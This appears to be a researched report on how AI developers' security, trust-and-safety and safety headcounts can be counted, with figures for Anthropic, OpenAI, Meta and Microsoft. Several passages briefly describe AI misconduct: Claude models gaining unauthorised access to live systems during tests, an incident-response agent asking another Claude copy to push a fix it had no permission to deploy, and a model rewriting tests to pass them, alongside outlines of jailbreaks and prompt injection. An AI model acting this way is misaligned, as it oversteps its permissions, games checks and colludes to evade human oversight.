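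Most trust and safety work also does nothing to prevent the theft of model weights. The listed duties of Anthropic's Safeguards engineer include monitoring models, preventing misuse and looking after users' well-being, but not protecting weights. Hiring a hundred more people for such jobs might make Anthropic's products much safer without making its weights any harder to steal.

On balance, the second argument is better if the question is how well a developer protects its models from theft. The first shows that misuse investigators resemble security staff, but not that they do the same job. A bank's fraud investigators and its vault guards both deal with thieves, but hiring more investigators doesn't make the vault harder to open. It still makes sense to include misuse safeguards in a wider figure, since a reader may want to know how many people a developer employs against hostile actors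 of any kind. That reason applies to only part of trust and safety, because much of the work there doesn't involve a hostile actor.

### Three people near the line

**Someone who detects rivals copying a model.** Rivals can copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over which uses are fraud and which are standard industry practice.

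Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an active customer might reach in a few months, so reviewing accounts individually wouldn't reveal much. Anthropic's staff look for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies.

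Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to treat distillation as abuse by users. At Anthropic, the role responsible for stopping it, *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, is in Safeguards and calls for experience in fields such as trust and safety or fraud investigation. OpenAI lists distillation among the areas of expertise it looks for in abuse investigators.

The detector is harder to classify by purpose. Copying harms the company, so this person has a stronger case for being counted under company protection than almost anyone else in Safeguards. But the detector works mostly by finding and closing accounts, and Anthropic argues that the copies also endanger the public because they lack the original's protections against misuse. The detector probably belongs in misuse safeguards, though a developer with many such staff would do well to report them separately.

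An investigator of hijacked customer accounts belongs in the narrow count of security staff, even if the job is in a trust and safety department. A criminal with a customer's password can read whatever that customer has stored with the developer, including old conversations and uploaded files. The investigator's work is information security by purpose, because keeping the criminal out prevents unauthorised access to data the company holds.

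It is harder to decide whether an investigator counts as security staff when the hijacker wants the model more than the data. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's API key (the credential that lets a customer's software use a model) and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An investigator would have to shut off the stolen key, which is information security work, and trace the attacks made with it, which is misuse safeguards work. The narrow count would be based on main duty, so it would include someone who mostly restores accounts to their owners but not someone who mostly traces attacks.

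Job titles are a poor guide to who counts as security staff. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) is on the account abuse team, but it is a trust and safety job because most of its duties concern who may be a customer. The analyst decides what proof of identity to ask users for, when to restore a suspended account, and how to treat resellers and users in restricted countries. Going by the title alone, a reader could easily mistake the job for one on the security department's Identity and Secrets team.

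**A reviewer of self-harm conversations** reads exchanges in which a user may be at risk and judges whether the model responded well. Anthropic tests how its models handle such conversations before releasing them, and works with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, to learn how Claude should answer. The company doesn't want the model simply to refuse to talk to someone in distress.

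There is no attacker in such a case, and nobody is trying to take anything from the company. The user may not have broken any rule. The reviewer is trust and safety staff and is included only in the broad count, and the word "security" fits this job less well than either of the others. An analyst who works on sextortion is also trust and safety staff, but faces an opponent who will change tactics to avoid detection.

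The three people could work in the same department. If a developer had ten people in each role, and the account investigators mostly restored accounts to their owners, the narrow count would include ten of the thirty and the broad count would include all of them.

### What Meta's 40,000 includes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published figures for "safety and security" staff since at least 2018. These figures show how large a total can become when it includes people who enforce rules on users.

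Silver, Facebook's vice-president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* in July 2018 that the company's safety and security teams were doubling that year to 20,000 people, including a "growing team of 7,500 content reviewers". Content reviewers do trust and safety work, deciding whether to remove posts that users or software have reported.

The 7,500 reviewers in July could have been anywhere from 37.5% to 75% of the total. The 20,000 figure was a target for the end of the year, and if the teams were doubling to reach it, they had started the year with about 10,000 people. The July total was presumably between those two numbers.

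A December 2018 update to the same post gives the total and the number of reviewers for the same date. Facebook then had over 30,000 people in safety and security, and about half were reviewers. That is around 15,000 reviewers, twice as many as in July. The total was also 50% above its target.

Facebook had 40,000 people working on safety and security in 2021, up from 10,000 five years earlier, according to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021). *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) quotes a spokesman as saying that the number included outside contractors who moderate content, but its opening sentence calls all 40,000 "employees". Meta (2022) reported over 15,000 reviewers at its partner companies. That is at least 37.5% of the 2021 total, but the two figures are four months apart.

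Meta's *Report September 2025* (2025), which the company submitted under the European Union's code on disinformation, lists around 40,000 people in safety and security, including around 15,000 content reviewers.

| Date | People in "safety and security" | Content reviewers | Reviewers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20,000, planned for the end of the year | 7,500 at the time | Not comparable |
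| December 2018 | Over 30,000 | About half | About 50% |
| October 2019 | Over 35,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| September 2021 | 40,000, including contractors | Not given | Unknown |
| September 2025 | Around 40,000 | Around 15,000 | About 37.5% |
| April 2026 | Around 40,000 | Not given | Unknown |

The 2025 share equals the faulty 2018 figure only by coincidence. When calculated with figures from matching dates, the reviewers' share fell from about half to a little over a third. The number of reviewers hardly changed, so nearly all the growth after 2018 was in other jobs.

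Excluding the reviewers leaves about 25,000 people, and they are not all information security staff either. In its 2025 report, Meta named ten kinds of expertise among the teams that deal with harmful content, including policy design, market specialists, product development and cybersecurity. It didn't break the total down any further, so the published figures are consistent with a cybersecurity staff of 500 or 5,000. Meta also uses the word "security" for work outside information security. On a page about elections, it credits its "security teams" with taking down networks of fake accounts that try to manipulate public debate, a job that would probably go to Safeguards at Anthropic.

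Meta's spending figures are another reason for caution. In 2021 the company said it had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security since 2016, and it later put the total since 2016 at more than $20 billion. In October 2024 its head of public policy in Canada told a parliamentary committee that the total was more than $50 billion, in testimony published by openparliament.ca (2024). But in April 2026 the company claimed only "over $30 billion" for the past decade. The $50 billion figure may have been a slip. The headcount stayed at 40,000 throughout.

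#### Changes since 2025

Meta has been moving content review from people to AI. In May 2025 it was already relying more on AI to enforce its content rules, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. In its example of a hijacked account, a human reviewer saw a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits as individually harmless, but the AI system recognised the combination as a threat. Meta intends to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled.

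Meta gave the same total a month later, telling the Philippine government in a letter of 17 April that it had around 40,000 people working on safety and security, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation*.

Other reports suggest large cuts in the number of people reviewing content. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that language models have replaced half of all requests for human review, and that for some types of content they may handle nine out of ten by the end of 2026. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s November interviews with Meta employees, one of whom described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta disputes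 that its moderation has got worse. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's reply that in recent tests its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

The figure of 40,000 is now hard to interpret. Meta may have made most of the cuts after April, hired other people to replace the reviewers, or kept repeating a round number that nobody had recently checked. The company doesn't seem to have published a new total since the spring.

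If Meta halved its reviewers from 15,000 to 7,500 and left every other team unchanged, its safety and security headcount would fall by almost 19%, from 40,000 to 32,500, even though the teams that protect its networks and model weights would lose no engineers.

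## AI red teams and safety researchers

A red team attacks something its employer owns in order to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. Security departments used the term long before AI developers borrowed it for tests of their models. At an AI developer, the term can now refer to any of three jobs, only one of which is normally information security.

### Three jobs called red teaming

A network red team acts as an intruder. Its members might send colleagues a fake email to obtain a password, use it to get into an engineer's account, and see how close they can get to the model weights. Detection and response staff often don't know the intrusion is a test, so the exercise also shows whether they would notice a real one.

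Capability testers find out what dangerous things a model can do. They may give it hacking exercises, or have biologists judge whether its advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. They often use a version of the model with few safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do.

Safeguard testers leave the protections on and try to get past them. They spend much of their time looking for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer a request it should refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a novel. When they find one, other staff retrain the model or adjust a classifier, and the testers try again.

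Capability testers and safeguard testers make up the AI red teams in the broad count. The network red team belongs with information security.

| Job | By purpose | By reporting line | By job classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network red team | Narrow count | Narrow count, if it reports to the security chief | Narrow count |
| Capability testers | Broad count only | Depends on the company | Narrow count for a hacking specialist, broad count for a biologist |
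| Safeguard testers | Broad count only, with a few exceptions | Depends on the company | Narrow count for a security engineer, broad count for a researcher |

A count of people working against misuse would be incomplete without capability testers. Misuse safeguards staff learn from their results what to look for, and the security department learns how much harm a thief could do with the weights. Still, testers fit awkwardly even in the broad count, because measuring a danger doesn't prevent it. If a developer learned that its model could help design a nerve agent and released it anyway, the testers would not have protected anyone.

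A few safeguard testers belong in the narrow count. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them. If the developer uses the agent internally and it can open confidential files, the attacker may get those files without stealing a password. A tester who mainly tries such attacks on the company's internal agents is doing information security work, whatever the team is called.

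### Where red teams report

Google and Microsoft have kept AI red teaming close to security. Daniel Fabian, who led the red teams that attack Google's own systems, introduced the company's AI red team in 2023. Other testers work at Google DeepMind, where they test its models for dangerous abilities. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and introduced it publicly on its security blog, although the team looks for harmful output as well as security flaws.

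Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, was part of the policy division in 2025. Governments are an important audience for the results, which may explain the placement. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team also does red teaming. Neither group would count as security staff based on reporting line.

At OpenAI, safety teams have done most of this work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee, described them during the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reports him saying that a safety systems team handled guardrails and evaluations, while a preparedness team dealt with the company's framework for catastrophic risks. He didn't include information security among the groups he described.

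OpenAI has since changed some of this. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving as the company merged safety work into research. Later that year, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gave a reason for such a change, which is that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. Spreading the testers across other teams may therefore make them more effective. It also makes them harder to count, because the central team's headcount falls to zero even if every tester keeps testing.

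Suppose two developers each have 100 information security staff and 30 people who test models. If the testers report to the security chief at one company and to the head of research at the other, a count by reporting line gives 130 security staff at the first and 100 at the second. A count by purpose gives both companies a narrow count of 100 and a broad count of 130. Comparing Microsoft with Anthropic by reporting line would probably overstate the size of Microsoft's security staff in the same way.

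### Researchers who study a model's aims

Alignment researchers study whether a model has the aims its makers intended, and how to train it to have them. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. The problems they study can arise even when the user is honest and nobody has broken in. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead rewrite the tests that the program has to pass.

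For that reason, these researchers are outside all three counts, including the broad one. One could reasonably object that if a developer lets AI agents work on its own code and systems, a model with the wrong aims would be rather like an untrustworthy employee, so studying its aims would be a kind of insider-risk work. The objection is right about some jobs, since an engineer who limits which files an internal agent can open, or who builds the monitor that stops it from copying weights, is doing information security. But a researcher who studies why models come to deceive people doesn't control access to anything, and the findings might take years to affect what any agent is allowed to do.

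Outsiders often confuse alignment researchers with red teams, partly because their work overlaps. Either group might test whether a model will lie to its user. One OpenAI job advert is for a researcher in "agent safety training and evaluations", a role that combines improving a model with testing it. Applicants may come from outside safety or alignment, so their earlier job titles may not identify them as safety staff.

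Companies encourage the confusion by giving one total for everybody. Kolter's figure of about 200 people covered the alignment team, the model policy team (which writes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave), and people who work on guardrails and investigations. Some of these employees belong in the broad count and others in none of the three counts, but he doesn't seem to have given numbers for each team.

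The total safety headcount can also hide changes in a smaller group within it. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's "AGI safety" staff had left by August 2024. These staff worked on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI's overall safety headcount could still have grown if the company was also hiring people to build guardrails.

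Members of a dissolved team may continue their work elsewhere in the company. According to a Gizmodo timeline, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and an apparent successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research once done by Superalignment and by another closed team, AGI Readiness. It is unclear from this account how much of that research had ended.

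### Olson's count of safety staff

The best-known attempt to count these people across companies is Olson's column of March 2026, which compares them to the passengers on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety. The arithmetic is right, and 373 people would fit on a large airliner, but the exact figures come from this summary alone and are less certain than if they were quoted from the column.

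It isn't clear whom Olson counted. In the column's opening, Olson refers to "safety-oriented roles". Mentat describes people who work full-time on safety, which is a stricter test. An engineer who spends three days a week on guardrails might have a safety-oriented role without working on safety full-time. Mentat also objects that the count doesn't define "safety", even though alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

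The companies' own totals suggest that Olson used a fairly narrow definition for at least some of them. The "hundreds" of safety staff Anthropic mentioned to Axios should mean at least 200. Adding Kolter's 200 for OpenAI gives at least 400, which is more than Olson's total for four companies. Anthropic may have hired many of these staff after March, but it probably also used a broader definition than Olson's.

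The average combines companies with safety teams of very different sizes. Mentat cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with roughly 200 at OpenAI. If Olson used the same figures, OpenAI accounted for more than half of the 373, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them. Applying the 3.4% average to each company would then badly overestimate xAI's safety team and underestimate OpenAI's. But Mentat doesn't say whether Olson used these numbers, so the 170 is only a guess.

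#### Whether 11,000 is the right denominator

Other reports of company size broadly support the denominator of 11,000. Olson put Anthropic at roughly 2,000 employees in a column published in February, extracted as *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Palazzolo put OpenAI at roughly 4,500 in an organisation chart for The Information, last updated in July. Subtracting both from 11,000 leaves about 4,500 people for Google DeepMind and xAI combined, or somewhat more if OpenAI was smaller in March. That is plausible, though it doesn't test the figures for those two companies.

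Anthropic's headcount is the least certain. Another of Palazzolo's charts gave it around 3,000 employees in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimated 4,747 in June. Anthropic can hardly have hired 1,700 people in about a month, so at least one figure was out of date or included people the other left out. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company's registration filing gave about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

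These disagreements affect the result less than the definition of safety staff does. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees in March rather than 2,000, the denominator would be 12,000 and the share would fall from 3.4% to 3.1%. Replacing the count of 200 safety staff at OpenAI with 15, a separate estimate of its technical safety researchers, would halve the share to 1.7%.

The percentage goes out of date quickly. By the end of September, Anthropic had 3,300 more employees than Olson reported in February. Adding them only to the denominator gives 2.6%, but that isn't a real estimate for September, since some of the new employees presumably work on safety.

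### The 2025 estimate of the field

The figure of 15 people at OpenAI comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates that the AI safety field worldwide has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Most of these people work at research institutes, universities and charities.

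Three of the developers Olson covered had only 85 of the 600 technical FTEs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The post also listed ten people in governance at Google DeepMind and ten at OpenAI. xAI didn't appear in either list.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives staff figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind that one reader found surprisingly small. The author explained that he was including teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability". He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". He agreed that he could be missing large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety.

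Counting only full-time safety teams removes much of the advantage of using full-time equivalents (FTEs). If twenty researchers at a company each spend half their time on safety, they do ten FTEs of safety work, but an estimate based on full-time teams counts none of it.

Other readers thought that individual numbers were too low or too high. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group listed with ten FTEs, estimated that it had 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs, or about six, were relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

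One commenter argued from past revisions that the post was probably undercounting by 50% to 100%. The new version gave more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2022 version gave fewer than 50. This is weak evidence that the current count is too low, because the author also changed his method. The new version assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so it counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010.

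| Figure | Date | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 FTE | September 2025 | Technical safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| 20 FTE | September 2025 | Governance staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| About 373 people | March 2026 | Safety staff, undefined, at those three companies and xAI | Olson, according to Mentat |
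| About 200 people | 2026 | OpenAI's safety groups, from alignment to investigations | Kolter, in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* |

Even if the commenter was right that the true number was double, the three companies would have had 170 technical safety researchers, less than half of Olson's total. Six months of hiring probably explains some of the gap. The difference in definitions probably explains more, since OpenAI's count alone rises from 15 to about 200 when it includes people who build guardrails, write model policy and investigate users.

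#### Why neither is a count of security staff

The field estimate has a category called "AI security", but its five organisations, with 21 FTEs in total, are all outside the big developers. The estimate's method would also be a poor way to find security staff, because engineers who protect model weights, unlike safety researchers, have good reason to publish very little.

Olson was asking how much companies spend on safety compared with making their models more powerful, so it makes sense to leave out the people who guard the network. But the 3.4% is misleading as a measure of security. If OpenAI, with 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, hired 100 engineers to protect its model weights, its safety share would fall slightly, from 4.4% to 4.3%.

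## Reassigned engineers, outside staff and AI agents

A developer can put more people on security without hiring anyone, by moving engineers from other work or by paying another company. It can also give some of the work to AI agents, which don't appear in a headcount.

### Anthropic's 150 product engineers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". The announcement followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but the reassignment came before them. The security team had started a company-wide push in early April because it had concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done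 so by early summer.

News reports described the move in ways that would lead to different counts of security staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the engineers moved to "security work starting in April" and left out reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* said they moved to the security, reliability and privacy "teams" and didn't mention April. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said the company "is seconding" 150 engineers to focus mainly on security, as if the move were just beginning. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) came closest to Anthropic's own wording. It called the move temporary, listed all three kinds of work and described it as part of an earlier push.

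Anthropic described only what its reassigned engineers worked on, so they clearly count as security staff only by purpose, and only while that work lasted. The same is true of the engineers OpenAI reassigned in August. Someone who relied on ITPro might add 150 people to Anthropic's security staff for September, when most of them had probably returned to building products. Axios could lead readers to assume that the engineers had new managers, which would make them security staff by reporting line.

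150 is too high a figure for security alone, even if staff are counted by the purpose of their work. Reliability engineers keep a service running, and a company would need most of their work even if it had no attackers. Privacy work, like the compliance team's work, is only partly about unauthorised access. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 150 did each kind of work.

If all 150 worked full-time on security for six months, a headcount taken during those months would rise by 150. A headcount taken after they left wouldn't rise at all. The average for the year would rise by 75 FTE:

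150 people × 6 months ÷ 12 months = 75 FTE

Six months is an assumption, and probably too long. The period from early April to early summer is two or three months, which would give 25 to 37.5 FTE.

| Assumption | Added to headcount during the push | Added to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 on security for six months | 150 | 75 FTE |
| All 150 on security for three months | 150 | 37.5 FTE |
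| All 150 on security for two months | 150 | 25 FTE |
| 50 of the 150 on security for three months | 50 | 12.5 FTE |

The total effort may have been larger than any of these figures, because Anthropic also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and didn't say how many.

The push was large for a company of Anthropic's size. If it had around 3,000 employees that May, the 150 were 5% of them. Product engineers on loan know their own systems well, so they are well suited to retiring an old service or restricting access to a database. But few of them could replace some specialists, such as investigators who trace intruders, even though both count equally in an FTE figure.

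### Microsoft's 34,000 engineers

Microsoft has published a far larger figure for its Secure Future Initiative, a programme that began in November 2023 to improve security across the company and its products. In September 2024, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) put the effort since the start at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. In April 2025, Microsoft added a duration, describing the equivalent of "34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months". That converts to about 31,200 engineer-years, an engineer-year being one engineer's full working time for a year:

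34,000 engineers × 11 months = 374,000 engineer-months

374,000 engineer-months ÷ 12 ≈ 31,200 engineer-years

This figure measures the amount of work and doesn't show how many people did it. About 31,200 people could have worked only on security for a year, or about 125,000 could have spent a quarter of their time on it. The second is probably closer to the truth, because Microsoft has made security part of every employee's performance review, and many of the results it lists are the kind that product teams produce alongside their other work. For example, it removed 6.3 million tenants, which are separate areas of its cloud that each belong to one organisation or test. Microsoft didn't explain in either announcement how it measured the time.

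It is unclear which 11 months Microsoft meant, because the initiative had been running for about 17 months by April 2025. November 2023 to September 2024 is roughly 11 months, so Microsoft may have repeated its earlier figure and stated the period it covered. If the 374,000 engineer-months were instead spread over all 17 months, the average would be 22,000 full-time engineers.

Later versions left out the duration. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) repeated the figure of 34,000 full-time engineers. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gave the equivalent of 35,000 engineers "working full time on security", while Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), published the same day, still gave 34,000. The 35,000 figure looks more like a current level of effort than a running total, which should have grown by much more than 1,000 in over a year.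 If Microsoft had kept up that level since November 2023, it would have put in about 70,000 engineer-years by November 2025, more than twice the amount it described in April.

In February 2026 a Portuguese press release, LIFT's *Microsoft reforça segurança digital com novas capacidades para proteger clientes* (2026), presented the equivalent as a team, crediting Microsoft with one equivalent to 35,000 engineers who work only on digital security. The November figure seems to be the latest from Microsoft itself. The company didn't repeat it in *Securing our future* (2026), which announced its next progress report, or on the web page that introduces the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

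Microsoft has called the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because Microsoft didn't halt development of its core software, as it had to do for its Trustworthy Computing security campaign 22 years earlier. This doesn't disprove the claim, since a company can do a huge amount of security work without stopping anything else. The objection is still useful because the number of engineers doesn't show what other work a company gave up to provide them. During Anthropic's much smaller push, product teams paused most new features.

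The 34,000 figure covers all of Microsoft, including Windows and the Azure cloud as well as the people who build its AI models. Microsoft would have needed most of this work even if it had never trained a model, so the figure can't be compared with the number of security staff at a company that does little besides train models.

### The 8% in "security-adjacent areas"

Anthropic once published a percentage that seems to include people outside its security team. Three sections of its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), which reproduces a letter of 5 October 2023 on nine subjects, cover related work but give no staff numbers. *Security controls including securing model weights*, where readers would most expect such a figure, refers them to a blog post. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions "a team of people" who enforce Anthropic's usage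 rules, and *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* names Security and Trust & Safety among six teams that lead research.

Seven months later, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that "around 8%" of all Anthropic employees were working on "security-adjacent areas" and that the company expected the proportion to grow.

"Security-adjacent" is a loose category. It could easily include an engineer who builds login systems in another department, and perhaps people who spend only part of the week on security. It probably doesn't include trust and safety staff, because Anthropic discussed their work separately and gave the 8% figure while describing its preparations to prevent theft of its model weights. The category is probably wider than the narrow count, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

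The 8% figure is roughly consistent with Jeffrey's estimate that the security team had "a few dozen" people in February 2024. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023 and roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Its total in May 2024 was presumably between those numbers, so 8% would be 24 to 75 people. However, the two figures may not describe the same group. If the 8% included many people outside the security department, the department's own share was lower.

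Employees well outside any such category can also do security work. Anthropic was then introducing multi-party authorisation, under which an employee needs a colleague's approval to get temporary access to sensitive systems. If 1,000 employees each spent one hour of a 40-hour week on such approvals, they would together do 25 FTE of security work, though none of them would be security staff. Microsoft's figure could include a lot of work like this.

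### People who work for other companies

Employers treat contractors differently in their published figures. Anthropic's headcount leaves out its contract guards, whereas Meta's 40,000 has included contractors who review content.

Contractors also do more technical work. Clinton reports that Anthropic has outside specialists attack its systems before major launches to find flaws that its own scans missed. A specialist who spends four weeks on such a test adds about 0.08 FTE to the year's work. The specialist would add one person to a headcount only if it were taken during the test, and most companies wouldn't include an outside tester anyway.

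Bug bounties are even harder to convert into a headcount, because they reward results rather than hours. A researcher may earn a large sum for a weekend's work, or search for months and earn nothing. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a platform on which independent researchers report flaws. Microsoft reported awarding $17 million to encourage responsible reports. That would pay 68 full-time researchers for a year at an assumed $250,000 each, but it doesn't show how many people did the work.

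Other outsiders test the models. ITPro identified Irregular, an Israeli start-up, as the testing firm involved in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check, before each evaluation, that the test environment is sealed off from the internet. Any Irregular engineers who do that check appear in Irregular's headcount, but if Anthropic ran the same test on its own machines, its own engineers would do the check and might be counted as its security staff. Even when testing is outsourced, somebody at Anthropic has to set the rules for outside testers and make sure they follow them.

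ITPro also mentions a partnership that will embed AI specialists from Accenture, a consulting firm, at Anthropic to monitor how it develops its models. They may work beside Anthropic's staff every day without appearing in its headcount.

Cloud providers' staff do much of the security work that a developer depends on. Customers can use Claude through Google's Vertex and Amazon's Bedrock. Google and Amazon engineers maintain the systems that run the models there, and if they did that badly, Anthropic's own security team could do little about it. But these engineers also protect thousands of other customers, so it would make no sense to count them all as Anthropic's security staff, and an outsider has no good way to work out Anthropic's share.

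A similar problem arises when the AI developer belongs to a larger company. Google DeepMind has had its own CISO, but it also relies on Google's networks and the central teams that defend them. An independent developer such as Anthropic has to hire people for many tasks that Google DeepMind can leave to Google.

For example, suppose a parent company has 100,000 employees, including 2,000 central security staff and an AI unit of 5,000 people, 50 of whom are the unit's own security staff. Counting only those 50 gives the unit a security share of 1%, which leaves out the work central staff do for it. Adding all the central staff gives 2,050 people, or 41% of the unit's size, which is much too high because most central staff spend their time on other products. A compromise is to assign the unit 5% of the central staff, since it has 5% of the company's employees. That adds 100 people, for a total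 of 150, or 3%.

The compromise is still a guess. Model weights attract more determined thieves than most of what a large company owns, so the central teams may spend much more than 5% of their time on the AI unit. Only the parent company could measure this. Without that measurement, a comparison between Google DeepMind and an independent developer will probably understate the size of Google DeepMind's security staff.

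### AI agents that do security work

Anthropic now uses AI agents for much of the routine work of its application security staff. According to Clinton, one of the security team's first automations was a program that read the design of a planned project, listed likely weaknesses and suggested fixes. It saved most of the application security team's time. Once the staff trusted its assessments, they let other teams approve their own projects whenever Claude rated the risk low enough.

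Several agents also review each proposed code change, each looking for a narrow set of problems. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has grown from 16% to 54%. Anthropic estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. When an alert goes off, another agent reads the activity records, looks for the cause and writes a report. Sometimes it also writes a fix, but it doesn't have permission to deploy it.

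Headcount doesn't include work done by AI agents. If ten application security engineers spent 60% of their time on design reviews and agents took over all the reviews, the team would gain 6 FTE of working time and still have ten people. If the company then moved six of them to other departments, the remaining four could do all the team's other work, but someone looking only at headcount would think the company had cut security by more than half.

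AI agents are very hard to include in a headcount, because a company can run one agent for a month or a thousand copies for an hour, and can stop them all when the work is done. Counting them might still seem natural. In April 2025, Clinton predicted in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* that AI "virtual employees" would soon have their own roles, accounts and passwords inside companies. The year before, Lattice, which makes software for managing staff performance, proposed giving AI bots places in organisation charts, but it dropped the idea after complaints.

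The main argument for expecting smaller security teams is that each person can now do much more. Clinton gives the example of a flaw that can only be removed by changing code throughout the company. A security chief used to ask every department for a small part of its engineers' time over several quarters. Claude can now make such changes, across tens of thousands of lines of code, in days. Microsoft built a system of agents that looks for combinations of weaknesses in its cloud services, and its security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so they lost little time on false alarms. If such gains are general, a team of 50 in 2026 may protect a company better than a team of 100 did in 2023.

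The counterargument is that AI also gives security staff more to check. There is now much more code, so there are more flaws of familiar kinds, and those that automated reviews miss are among the hardest to find.

The number of people needed depends on which grows faster:

staff needed = previous staff × growth in code ÷ growth in the code each person can check

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic has grown eightfold. If the number of engineers had stayed the same, the company would need twice as many security engineers to maintain the same level of scrutiny if agents let each of them check four times as much code, or half as many if each could check sixteen times as much. But Anthropic has also hired many more engineers. If their number had tripled, the total amount of code would have grown 24-fold, and the company would need 50% more security engineers even with the sixteenfold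 gain. The formula simplifies by treating all code as equally risky, whereas Anthropic still requires people to approve every change in some parts of its code.

The agents also need supervision. Anthropic treats them as a new kind of insider threat, records everything they do and has people check a sample of their approvals. Before relying on a new reviewing agent, staff try to get harmful changes past it. After one model upgrade, the incident-response agent messaged another copy of Claude on the workplace messaging service Slack, requesting that it push a repair the first agent had no permission to make. A human review stopped the change. When Anthropic sets limits on an agent, it now considers which other agents that agent can reach.

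Clinton doesn't give the number of security staff before and after these changes, so it's unclear from his account which effect is larger. He was also writing on a site that promotes Claude, so he had a reason to stress what Claude can do. He expects the cost of automated scanning to grow with the amount of code, so some of the growth in security spending will go to computing rather than salaries, and a developer could double its scanning without adding security staff.

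The April push suggests that, at Anthropic at least, agents haven't yet reduced the need for people. The company probably uses AI in its security work as heavily as anyone, and it still moved about 150 engineers off its products, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its older methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. Without agents to help, it might have needed more engineers.

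## One developer counted under several definitions

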